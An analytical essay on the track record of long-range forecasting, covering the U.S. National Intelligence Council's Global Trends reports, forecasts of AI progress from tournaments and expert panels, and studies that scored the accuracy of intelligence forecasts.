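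In the caliphate scenario, the Council imagined a movement that spread over the internet, held ungoverned territory and won pledges of loyalty from Muslims in many countries. The Islamic State did all three, but the details were wrong. The Council's caliph was a young preacher moderate enough for the pope to contact, whereas the real one led a terrorist army. The scenario would have helped officials think about online recruitment but misled them about what kind of leader to expect.

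### Where it failed

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), two psychologists who study forecasting, point out that almost nobody foresaw the September 11 attacks or the 2008 crisis. It would be unfair to expect a fifteen-year report to name the month and the target, but fairer to ask whether the Council described that kind of event.

The 2000 edition of Global Trends only partly anticipated September 11. It expected terrorists to rely on loose international networks instead of states, and to seek mass casualties. Horowitz and Tetlock found one paragraph on the risk to the United States, within a long list of threats, and no mention of al-Qaeda, which had bombed two American embassies in 1998. Horowitz told the Washington Times that people inside and outside government had seen the threat from nonstate groups growing but lacked the imagination to see where it could lead. The Council identified the trend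 but did not consider what a much larger attack would look like.

The financial crisis did more damage to the forecasts, because so many of them depended on growth. A scathing review by NightWatch, an intelligence newsletter, carried by Townhall (2012), found that almost all the judgments in the 1997 edition assumed continued world growth, although the Council never said so. The review goes too far when it says a worse assessment of trends is hard to imagine, since the Council was right, for instance, that Saddam Hussein would lose power by 2010. But the unstated assumption is a serious flaw, because a single crash can spoil many of the forecasts that share it, and a reader who sees thirty separate judgments will think the risk is better spread than it is. Forecasts about AI that all assume continued investment would have the same weakness.

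The Asian crisis did not make the Council more cautious about growth. In 2000, during the last months of the technology boom, it forecast that growth would return to the rates of the 1960s.

The Council made a similar mistake about energy. Each forecast reflected the market of its day, although the horizon was long enough for the market to change direction more than once. In 2004 the Council listed as a relative certainty that there was enough energy in the ground to meet demand. By November 2008 Americans had paid four dollars a gallon for petrol, and the Council forecast scarcity and a move to cleaner fuels. By 2012 fracking was producing a glut of gas, and the Council forecast American energy independence within ten to twenty years. Adesnik noted that it had acknowledged the first reversal but not the second. The 2012 forecast was the most accurate of the three, though Europe's loss of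 Russian gas in 2022 showed that scarcity can still matter in geopolitics.

Judgments about Russia have been a problem throughout the series, and reviewers' verdicts on them have depended on when they wrote. In 2000 the Council expected Russia to have "dramatically reduced resources" for world leadership by 2015. Pavgi, writing in December 2014 as the rouble was collapsing, treated this as a fair description. Gordon agreed, calling Russia a great power in decline. By January 2020, after Russia had interfered in Western elections, Defense One listed a similar 2004 judgment among the Council's mistakes. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine makes that verdict look stronger. The Council was right about Russia's shrinking workforce and poor public health, but wrongly assumed that decline would make Russia less dangerous.

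The Council's judgment that globalization was "irreversible" is the hardest to grade. Defense One called it wrong, although the Council had said that a pandemic or a major terrorist attack could slow or even stop the process. World trade is still much larger than it was in 2004, so globalization has not gone into reverse as it did in the 1930s. But "irreversible" implies that governments could not reverse it, and since 2018 the United States has shown that a government can raise tariffs to levels most economists had thought would not return. The word also contradicted the Council's own list of possible shocks. The Council could instead have said that trade would probably keep growing and given a probability.

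### Did the "certainties" hold more often than the "uncertainties"?

The 2020 and 2025 editions offer a better sample than the examples critics favour, because the Council itself listed the relative certainties and key uncertainties before it knew the outcome. The two tables contain about twenty certainties, and on a generous reading about nine in ten held. The world economy grew, the established powers aged, political Islam remained a strong force, and the United States remained the most powerful country. The judgment on globalization is the clearest exception. Another certainty, from 2008, was that economic growth and 1.2 billion more people would strain supplies of energy, food and water. It was half right, because the population grew as expected but the energy shortage mostly did not occur.

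This is a much better record than five hits out of fourteen, but the claims were much easier to get right. Nearly every certainty described something that was already true when the Council wrote it. Someone who had assumed in 2004 that the main features of the world would persist would have done about as well. Some certainties were also very hard to get wrong. Almost no event could disprove the 2008 claim that "the potential for conflict will increase" in the Middle East, because that potential can grow even in a year without a war.

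Most of the key uncertainties are questions that begin with "whether", so they cannot fail in the same way, but they can be checked against what happened. At least five of the eight in the 2025 edition ended with little change. The world did not complete a transition away from oil and gas, China and Russia did not become more democratic, and the Arab-Israeli conflict did not end peacefully. Fear of Iran has not led any neighbour to build a nuclear weapon, and the major powers have done little to reform international institutions. Another question was whether protectionism would return, and it clearly did. The Council deserves credit for asking it, since it had called globalization largely irreversible only four years earlier.

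Both columns mostly turned out as an assumption of continuity would have suggested, which makes the labels less informative than they look. A completed energy transition by 2025 was always improbable, whereas a return of protectionism during a financial crisis was a real possibility, yet the Council put both under the same heading. A reader who took "uncertain" to mean a 50 percent chance would have a Brier score of 0.25 on the five questions that ended with no great change. A forecaster who gave each change a 15 percent chance would have scored 0.02. I chose the 15 percent figure with hindsight, but many experts in 2008 would have given a low figure for at least the energy transition and the peace settlement if the Council had asked for one.

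### What Horowitz and Tetlock objected to

The Foreign Policy article, published three months before the 2030 edition, describes most of the weaknesses above. Its first criticism is that the Council tended to treat the conventional wisdom of the day as a guide to the future. Many of the trends the Council correctly forecast in the early editions, such as closer integration in Western Europe, were already under way in 1997. Other successful forecasts were close to truisms, such as the one that some states would fail to meet their citizens' basic needs.

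Their second complaint is hedging. They counted 110 uses of "could" in the 119-page 2020 edition, about one per page, and 220 in the 2025 edition, including nine in the first two pages of its introduction. "Could" has no agreed meaning, and Horowitz and Tetlock observe that readers may take it to mean anything from a tiny fraction of one percent to 50 percent or more. The count alone doesn't prove much, since a careful writer about the distant future needs conditional verbs. By 2012, though, the Council was using standard words tied to probabilities in other products, but not in Global Trends.

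They describe another kind of hedging in the 2000 edition, which has a page of "significant discontinuities" outside its four scenarios. One was domestic turmoil in Egypt, which happened in 2011. Others were an alliance of China, India and Russia, and an Asian trade organisation that excluded the United States. Because the list was so varied, someone could claim a successful prediction whatever happened.

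The article is less hostile than its best-known lines suggest. Horowitz and Tetlock praise the Council for consulting widely, encouraging disagreement and avoiding easy forecasts, such as another decade of peace between France and Germany. They think modesty is right when forecasting fifteen years ahead, and they suggest, as a hypothesis to be tested, that the exercise may make analysts better at shorter forecasts. They also doubt that anyone can do much better than chance that far ahead. Their line that experts barely beat "dart-throwing chimps" over five years is a loose summary of Tetlock's research. *Long range subjective probability*, which Tetlock co-wrote, later corrected the popular version, explaining that the experts had struggled to beat well-informed outsiders and simple extrapolation, but that the research had not shown that they did no better than chance.

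They recommended two main changes. First, the Council should attach probabilities, or at least ranges, to possible outcomes, and if the experts' estimates differed widely, it should say which schools of thought produced the high and low figures. Second, it should give each scenario its own indicators, which they call signposts. For "BRICs' Bust-Up", the 2025 edition's scenario of a clash between China and India over resources, the Council would decide in advance what an observer should expect to see each year if the clash were coming.

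Signposts matter because scenarios can distort people's judgment. The more scenarios people write, the more likely each one tends to seem, and the probabilities they assign can add up to nearly 200 percent, though the total cannot logically exceed 100. People also adjust their estimates too little for the length of the forecast. If a regime has a 5 percent chance of falling in any given week, its chance of falling within four weeks is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, but experts often give roughly the same figure for the month as for the week. Over twenty years, this error could be very large.

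Horowitz and Tetlock had a stake in the remedy. They disclosed that they belonged to a team competing in a government forecasting tournament, where contestants had to state probabilities. The tournament's longest questions ran for about two years, so its results couldn't show that the same methods would work over fifteen. They acknowledged this too, and argued that even learning the limits of foresight would be worthwhile.

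### "Explorations" or predictions?

The authors usually reply that critics are wrong to judge the reports as predictions. Gordon told Pavgi that the 2000 edition offered "explorations, likely and potential changes" rather than predictions. The National Intelligence Council said the 2025 edition was meant to stimulate strategic thinking, and in the 2030 edition it called predicting the future "an impossible feat".

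This defence works for the scenarios. Defense One counted a war over Taiwan and the creation of a Palestinian state as errors, although the war came from a scenario that the Council never said was likely. It also gave the Council credit for a fictional diary entry about "America Firster" groups. Neither the war nor the diary entry should count as a prediction. A set of scenarios succeeds if it prepares people for what happens, and most of the scenarios usually won't happen.

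The defense that Global Trends does not make predictions doesn't cover all of its judgments. The 1997 edition was openly a forecast, and a table headed "relative certainties" is a set of predictions. Its authors also claim successes, so readers can fairly count the failures too. Gordon claimed a success on China. Mathew Burrows, who led several editions, said that the 2008 crisis had borne out the Council's 2004 concerns about European welfare spending. Adesnik replied that the main finding on Europe in that year's report was that an enlarged union could "increase its weight on the international scene".

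*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), an essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, raised a different objection to Horowitz and Tetlock. If a forecast leads a government to change its policy, the new policy may change the outcome, so accuracy may be the wrong test. The essay also suggested that the reports reveal more about the present than the future, because writing them makes analysts spell out their assumptions. Spelling out assumptions is useful, but writing a report doesn't guarantee that analysts will do it. In 1997, the Council left its most important assumption about growth unstated.

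The point about policy applies only to some judgments. A warning from Washington could affect an alliance or a weapons programme, but not the number of pensioners in Japan. Tetlock and Mellers likewise note that a warning can prevent the event it describes and then look like a false alarm. Assessments of AI will often face this problem. If a lab warns that a model could help people make a biological weapon, adds safeguards and sees no attack, the warning may have been wrong or the safeguards may have prevented an attack. The forecast should therefore give one probability of an attack without the safeguards and another with them.

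### How far to trust any of these tallies

The choice of examples can greatly change the Council's measured success rate. It is about a third for the critics' favourite examples and about nine in ten for the Council's own certainties. Neither figure is its true accuracy, because critics look for memorable failures and the Council chose certainties that were hard to get wrong. The National Interest's *Can Washington Successfully Prepare for the Future?* describes a one-page paper from 2001 that has the same bias as the critics. In it, Linton Wells, a Pentagon official, showed how little each decade of the twentieth century had resembled what people expected at its start, and concluded that 2010 would be "very little like we expect". The September 11 attacks happened five months later. Wells's list is a good argument against confident planning, but it includes only surprises and omits everything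 that stayed the same, such as which countries were rich.

Hindsight also changes how people read the text. The diary entry about "America Firster" groups is one detail in a long report, and it looks prophetic only because of who won the 2016 election. A reader in 2010 would probably have passed over it. Tetlock said at an event described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that people often predict poorly and are then very confident in the explanations they construct afterwards. The same bias works against the Council when critics say it should obviously have foreseen the 2008 crisis.

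Vague wording does the most harm because it prevents readers from fairly judging whether a forecast was right or wrong. The 2030 edition opened by claiming that no country would be a "hegemonic power" by 2030, but also said that the United States would most likely remain "first among equals". Adesnik pointed out that the Council defined neither hegemony nor the "unipolar moment" that it said was over. Newspapers reported the edition as predicting both the end of American superpower status and its survival. Both readings will probably still have defenders in 2030.

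*Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), by James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School and former CIA analyst Roger George, examines the forecasts in the 2025 edition. Wirtz and George complain that scholars and intelligence officers have spent little time studying what makes long-range forecasts accurate, what causes mistakes and why some developments are missed altogether. They concluded that several analytical biases had shaped the edition, and that American long-range estimates in general give too little weight to one critical factor. If they are right, some of the errors are systematic and will recur under a new team unless someone corrects the method. The paper was published three years before the edition's target date, so it could not consider the 2025 tariffs, which settled the edition's question about protectionism.

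Even allowing for these problems, the Council did well when something physical or slow limited the outcome, such as the number of people already born or the years it takes to build a missile. It did poorly when the outcome depended on prices, confidence or one leader's decisions, even if it described the subject as a trend. To measure this difference properly, someone would have to list every forecast in an edition before looking at the outcomes, sort them by type, have several people grade them independently and compare the results with a simple forecast of no change.

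## How well did Global Trends and other forecasters foresee AI?

The National Intelligence Council foresaw some of AI's effects, especially on jobs, but not how soon one program would be able to do many kinds of intellectual work. It never gave a date or a probability for advanced AI, so nobody can score much of what it wrote. Forecasters who gave numbers also mostly guessed too low, though their one-year forecasts were fairly accurate.

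### Six technologies out of 102

The National Intelligence Council's closest look at technology for the 2025 edition of Global Trends was *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), prepared by a contractor, SRI Consulting Business Intelligence. The firm's analysts had to pick the six civilian technologies most likely to strengthen or weaken American power by 2025. They called a technology disruptive if it could noticeably change the country's geopolitical position, military strength, economy or social cohesion, even briefly.

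The analysts gathered ideas through a wiki, a workshop and a search of the firm's own research. They grouped the ideas, described what each technology might disrupt, screened them against the Council's criteria and cut 102 candidates to six. They then wrote a profile of each of the six, with a list of signposts to watch and four scenarios built from two main uncertainties.

| Technology | What the analysts thought possible | The position in 2025 | Verdict |
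|---|---|---|---|
| Biogerontechnology (slowing ageing) | Longer lives and fewer years of illness | No regulator had approved a drug to slow human ageing | Miss |
| Energy storage | A move away from fossil fuels through batteries or hydrogen | Batteries had become far cheaper and electric cars common, but hydrogen had made little progress | Hit |
| Biofuels | A large-scale alternative to petrol, made from nonfood crops | Biofuels supplied only a few percent of the world's transport energy, mostly from food crops | Miss |
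| Clean coal | Coal power with most of its carbon captured | Very few coal plants captured carbon, and coal's share of American electricity had fallen from half to about a sixth | Miss |
| Service robotics | More autonomous weapons, and robots caring for the elderly | Drones had changed warfare, but few households had more than a robot vacuum cleaner | Partial |
| The Internet of Things | Everyday objects online, down to food packages | Billions of devices were online, many of them insecure, but not the food packages | Partial |

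Three of the six picks were about energy, which fits the Council's habit of projecting current prices forward. The analysts thought an oil crisis might push the price to $100 a barrel or higher, but oil had already passed $100 when the study came out in April 2008.

AI was not on the list, and it appears in the study mainly as something robots lacked. The analysts wrote that "truly intelligent robots are unlikely to emerge by 2025" because AI was the main barrier, and that robotics probably wouldn't transform geopolitics without a massive advance in AI. Both statements were reasonable, and the second correctly identified the most important assumption. But because the analysts did not profile AI separately, they never considered what such an advance would do outside robotics. By 2025 the most capable AI systems were programs that wrote text and software.

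One of their scenarios, "Lost Patience", came fairly close. In that scenario, AI improves a great deal by 2025, but too late to keep robot makers interested, so the advances go into other products. A government watching the signposts would still have learned little about language models. The signposts included funding for robotics, the launch of Chinese household robots, and a toy robot being able to fetch an object for its owner.

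It would be harsh to blame analysts in 2008 for leaving AI out, because the neural networks behind today's systems only began to win image-recognition contests decisively in 2012. The bigger weakness was that the Council commissioned the selection only once, for a report about the world seventeen years ahead. Repeating it every two years would probably have put AI on the list by 2014 or 2016.

### From factory robots to "runaway AI"

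In the 2030 edition, published in 2012, the Council treated automation largely as a manufacturing technology. It grouped robotics with 3D printing and expected both to change patterns of work in rich and poor countries.

The National Intelligence Council took a broader view in the 2035 edition of Global Trends, published in 2017. It wrote that automation and AI threatened jobs at every level, "even white-collar services", and might change industries faster than economies could adjust. It added that poor countries could lose their usual route to growth because factories would need fewer unskilled workers. The Council also warned that without regulatory standards AI was likely to be "inherently dangerous to humans", even if it was less capable than a human mind. It called the existential risks from some uses of AI, synthetic biology and genome editing "real".

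The Council's best judgment on AI was its point about white-collar work. Many people at the time expected automation to affect mainly drivers and factory workers. Some evidence suggests that the Council's judgment is coming true, though the cause is uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with a year's experience or less made up 15 percent of new hires at the fifteen largest technology companies in both 2019 and 2023, but about 7 percent in late 2025. Some of the forecasters the institute surveyed blamed AI, and others pointed to the wider economy.

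The 2040 edition has much more on AI. The main judgment in its *Technology* chapter is that by 2040 AI applications "will benefit almost every aspect of life", from healthcare to crop yields. It also forecasts that AI will transform almost all industries, give armies that use it strong advantages, and help authoritarian governments watch their citizens. The chapter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a future system that may match or exceed a human's capacity to understand and learn, but gives no date or probability for it. ODNI's accompanying timeline runs past 2060 and carries the note "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

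In the last paragraph, on existential risks, the Council listed "runaway AI" beside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It called them "low-probability, high-impact events" that are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and advised identifying such risks and planning for them. This is sensible advice, but the Council had no clear basis for calling runaway AI "low-probability". If analysts don't know when general AI will arrive or what it will be able to do, they can't know that its dangers are improbable. The Council could have given a wide probability range, such as 1 to 20 percent, and explained what would raise or lower it.

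### Wrong, or too vague to be wrong?

Some of these judgments were mistaken. The timeline in the 2040 edition divides AI into systems that perform "one specific task", such as spam filters and autopilots, and general intelligence that matches people, with nothing in between. These categories were already out of date when the Council published them, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 nine months earlier, in June 2020, and that one language model could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. The Council also repeated an estimate that 64 billion objects would be online by 2025, but industry counts for that year were closer to 20 billion.

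Far more of the chapter is too vague to be proved wrong. The claim that AI could "benefit almost every aspect of life" would be true if AI improved each aspect slightly or if it replaced most human work, and governments would need very different policies for the two cases. The statement that AGI's emergence is "unclear" will stay true until somebody builds it. The 2017 warning about unregulated AI is also too vague to test, because the Council didn't say what kind of danger it meant, or how much. The academic reviewers had told the Council years earlier that it underestimated speed, but without rates or dates in the text, readers can't tell whether the Council had taken the advice.

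### A tournament with probabilities

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, collected numerical forecasts from 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade each other through written arguments, and revised their figures.

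The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The biggest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. Their Brier scores on this question were about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 they would have received for saying 50 percent.

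An event with a 2.3 percent chance does sometimes happen, so one surprise proves little. But both groups also underestimated AI on three standard tests:

| Test | Superforecasters' probability of the actual result | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

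These four mistakes probably share a cause. All four results came from the rapid improvement of language models, so a forecaster who misjudged that would get all of them wrong. General pessimism about technology alone doesn't explain the mistakes, because the participants were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

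Across all 38 questions, the typical participant was no more accurate than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat extending the trend. These simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. Still, an AI assessment should show the simple trend beside the experts' forecast, so that readers can see where the experts depart from it and ask why.

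The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future deserved more trust, but it found no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. With only 38 questions resolved, a weak link could still appear later. For now, a good short-term record is little reason to believe someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

### A panel of 339 experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's next project, an ongoing monthly survey of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For most quantities, the panelists give low, central and high forecasts, and they explain their reasoning. The panel began in mid-2025, and most of its questions are about 2027, 2030 or 2040.

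The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. For example, the median forecast was that AI would score 75 percent by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The panelists disagreed widely, and about half the total variation in their forecasts came from differences between people rather than from each person's own uncertainty.

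LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports on a survey of its expert panel in August and September 2025. The experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, rising to 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Sceptics argued that they need new concepts, whereas an olympiad problem can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. They also noted that AI could solve fewer than 10 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's fourth and hardest tier.

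AI overcame both obstacles within about fourteen months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of that tier. A model that good has almost certainly passed 75 percent on the easier tiers, about four years before the panel's date. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

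The 10 percent figure partly reflects the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Some panelists gave low forecasts partly because they thought this made the early dates almost impossible, whatever AI could do.

The institute itself misread the answers to another question. It first reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked experts to predict how the panel would describe progress in 2030. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its figures after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* post objected. Government analysts who use numbers from such panels should first check the wording of the questions.

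The panel's forecasts about programming became outdated even faster. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on a coding test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the set of hard problems had only fifteen in it. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so a couple of lucky answers could have made much of the difference.

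The panel's visible errors also exaggerate its tendency to underestimate progress. A forecast for 2030 can be proven wrong by 2026 only if progress has already exceeded it. Nobody will know until 2030 whether some of the forecasts are too high. The tournament's fixed-date questions are fairer evidence, and they also show that forecasters underestimated AI progress.

### One year ahead

Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers, predicted the state of AI a year ahead.

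| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% soon after) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (72% soon after) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
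| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, except on the hacking benchmark. Their forecasts of developments outside the tests were less accurate, with some too high and others too low. For example, they gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Forecasters can extend a clear recent trend in benchmark scores, but the effects on business and security depend on what people do with the models.

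These forecasters were unusually bullish, with half of them expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected such machines later did about as well as the rest, which suggests that the short forecasting horizon contributed more to the group's success than its optimism did. The comparison with the 2022 tournament is rough because the people and the questions were different.

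### How often should an AI assessment change?

The Council publishes Global Trends every four years, so the latest edition available to an official who took office in January 2025 would have been Global Trends 2040, which predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Progress since then has been too fast for that schedule. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles by acting in them. The foundation reported then that people could solve every puzzle and that the best models scored under 1 percent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard version of the test, and 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An assessment published in March would have been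 badly out of date by November.

Errors in growth rates also compound. Suppose an analyst expects a quantity to triple every year, and it grows 4.8-fold, roughly as the AI companies' revenue did in 2025. After one year the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6. After four years, if both rates continue, it is too low by 1.6⁴, or about 6.6. An analyst who restarts each year from the latest figure stays within a factor of 1.6, even without correcting the growth rate.

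Forecasters need to repeat the same questions as well as publish often. The expert panel runs a survey every month, but usually on new subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel repeated its question about AI's importance to society by 2040 after nine months. On a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050. While the survey was running, a new model came within twenty minutes of the experts' end-of-year forecast for the length of software task AI could handle.

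For years, surveys of AI researchers have moved toward earlier dates for human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, describes the shift as consistent. If forecasters expect next year's news to raise their probability of human-level AI by a given date, they should raise it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next year. If they think next year's figure is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, they should say 20 percent today. A few upward revisions can be bad luck, but after a decade of them analysts should suspect they are reacting too slowly.

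Different parts of an assessment should have different horizons. Forecasts of what AI systems can do should cover about a year and be reviewed every three months. Forecasts of data centres and electricity can cover five years and be updated yearly, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. Scenarios for 2040 can keep the four-year cycle, as long as nobody uses them to predict next year's models.

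Analysts also need a rule for reopening a forecast between reviews. A simple one is to reopen it whenever a result arrives well before its predicted date, as the coding score did. The rule should exclude very small tests, or the analysts will keep reacting to noise.

Quarterly reviews would be expensive for a small team, and benchmarks become obsolete. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5 percent to near-perfect in fourteen months, so the tier can no longer show whether AI is improving. Assessors should therefore also track some quantities that will still be informative in ten years. The panel already forecasts one, the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI. That share was about 4 percent in late 2024, and the median expert expects it to reach 18 percent by 2030.

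## How accurate are intelligence forecasts when someone scores them?

Intelligence analysts forecast well over periods of up to about a year, at least in the few places where anyone has checked. The best evidence comes from a Canadian office whose analysts correctly predicted whether an event would happen in 94 percent of their forecasts. Hardly anyone has scored intelligence forecasts over five years or more, so these results give only weak reason to trust a report like Global Trends.

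### Why agencies rarely kept score

American agencies began writing "postmortems" on their Estimates in 1952, but these listed gaps in collection and research and did not assess the judgments. In 1955 the agency heads approved a second kind of review, the validity study, in which analysts compared an old Estimate with what had happened. They had completed about 150 by 1962.

Some of the studies were frank, such as a 1958 review of the Estimates on the Soviet Union, which traced the worst errors to analysts' reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change. But the reviewers only sorted judgments into valid, flawed and impossible to tell, without percentages. They also sometimes misunderstood probability. One study called an Estimate on Algeria incorrect because no settlement came within a year, but the Estimate had given a settlement a somewhat better than even chance, and an event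 with a 55 percent chance, for example, should fail to happen almost half the time.

Sherman Kent, whose office ran the programme, was relieved when it gradually ended. His deputy, Abbot Smith, argued in 1969 that a full tally wasn't worth making. The Estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments. Many were conditional, and many were so easy that a good average would show little skill, like a professional baseball team's record against amateurs. The agencies kept a running score for one year in the 1970s, and half of the events never resolved.

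*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) adds that analysts seldom state numerical probabilities, that agencies don't routinely record outcomes, and that some people may fear what scoring would show. By 2016, however, ODNI was checking the accuracy of key judgments in the products it reviewed each year. Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, said that the CIA tracked its judgments too, and that the numbers looked like fielding percentages in baseball, which are usually above 95 percent. Smith's objection applies here, because an outsider can't interpret that figure without knowing how hard the questions were.

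### Replies to the usual objections

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, answer most of Smith's argument. They accept that nobody can call a single probabilistic forecast right or wrong. But they argue that evaluators can distinguish skill from luck over many forecasts, just as many hands of poker show whether a player misjudges the odds.

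Some intelligence scholars object that every question is unique, so an average across them means nothing. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the purpose is to evaluate the analysts, not to work out the true probability of each event. If the same questions recurred, agencies could estimate the odds from past results and would hardly need analysts' judgment.

They take the point about easy questions more seriously. Someone who correctly gives a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads will average a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who correctly gives the top card of a shuffled deck a one in thirteen chance of being an ace will average 1/13 × 12/13, or about 0.07. Neither forecast could be improved, so scores are only comparable between people who work on similar questions.

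Analysts also don't have to publish numbers. A scorer can use the middle of the range that each standard phrase covers, or analysts can record a number privately. Scoring would also cost little. Friedman and Zeckhauser calculate that four people, each scoring one judgment a day, could have kept up with Smith's 25,000 judgments over twenty years. That assumes they work weekends. Without weekends it would take about five people, whose salaries would still be a tiny part of an intelligence budget.

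Scores would also help analysts and their agencies. An analyst who got one famous case wrong could point to a good overall record. Agencies could find out whether each of their practices, such as the long review process, structured analytic techniques and the ICD 203 standards, makes forecasts more accurate.

### The Canadian forecasts

Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for the prime minister's department and other senior officials. He had his analysts give each forecast a number on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, but the numbers did not appear in the finished reports. David Mandel, a defence scientist who joined Barnes in the study, explained in Policy Options that the numbers reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean and provided a record that could be scored.

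Mandel and Barnes took 3,881 judgments from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. About 60 percent were plain forecasts, 15 percent were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), and the rest explained past or current events. Two outside experts judged the outcomes. After dropping forecasts with no numerical probability or no clear outcome, and a few others, they were left with 1,514 forecasts by fifteen analysts.

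The average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who somehow knew what share of all the events would happen, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240. The difference comes from two components:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The 0.182 measures how well the analysts distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't (higher is better), and the 0.016 measures their calibration error (lower is better). Most of that error came from underconfidence. On average, their probabilities were about eight percentage points too close to 50 percent, and the gap was wider on questions that were difficult or important to policymakers. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't.

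Excluding the vague forecasts improved the score only a little. When Mandel and Barnes included those with words such as "could" and counted them as 50 percent, the score worsened to 0.097. Separately, adding back the forecasts with unclear outcomes worsened the original score to 0.090.

Tetlock and Mellers, who led the winning team in an American forecasting tournament, doubted that the questions were hard. In *Judging political judgment* (2014), they pointed out that 96 percent of the forecasts covered less than a year, and that more than half scored 0 or 0.01, which is almost perfect. The experts who rated difficulty did so after the events, when many outcomes look obvious. Tetlock and Mellers also noted that the Brier score treats a missed disaster and a false alarm as equally bad, so an analyst whose only mistake was about a world war would still have an excellent score.

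Their criticism limits what the study can show, but easy questions alone can't explain a score of 0.074 against a benchmark of 0.240. To score that well, analysts had to know which events were likely. The reports were also real, written for officials who could complain. It remains unknown whether another office, or the same one working on Russia or China, would do as well.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian work and again found high accuracy and underconfidence. They also found that the forecasts lose much of their accuracy if readers interpret the verbal terms for themselves.

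Standard tradecraft training is poorly suited to correcting underconfidence, because it warns analysts almost entirely against overconfidence. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that such warnings make analysts hedge all their judgments, including well-founded ones. However, an American study from the 1970s found slight overconfidence among military analysts, so each agency needs to measure its own bias before correcting it.

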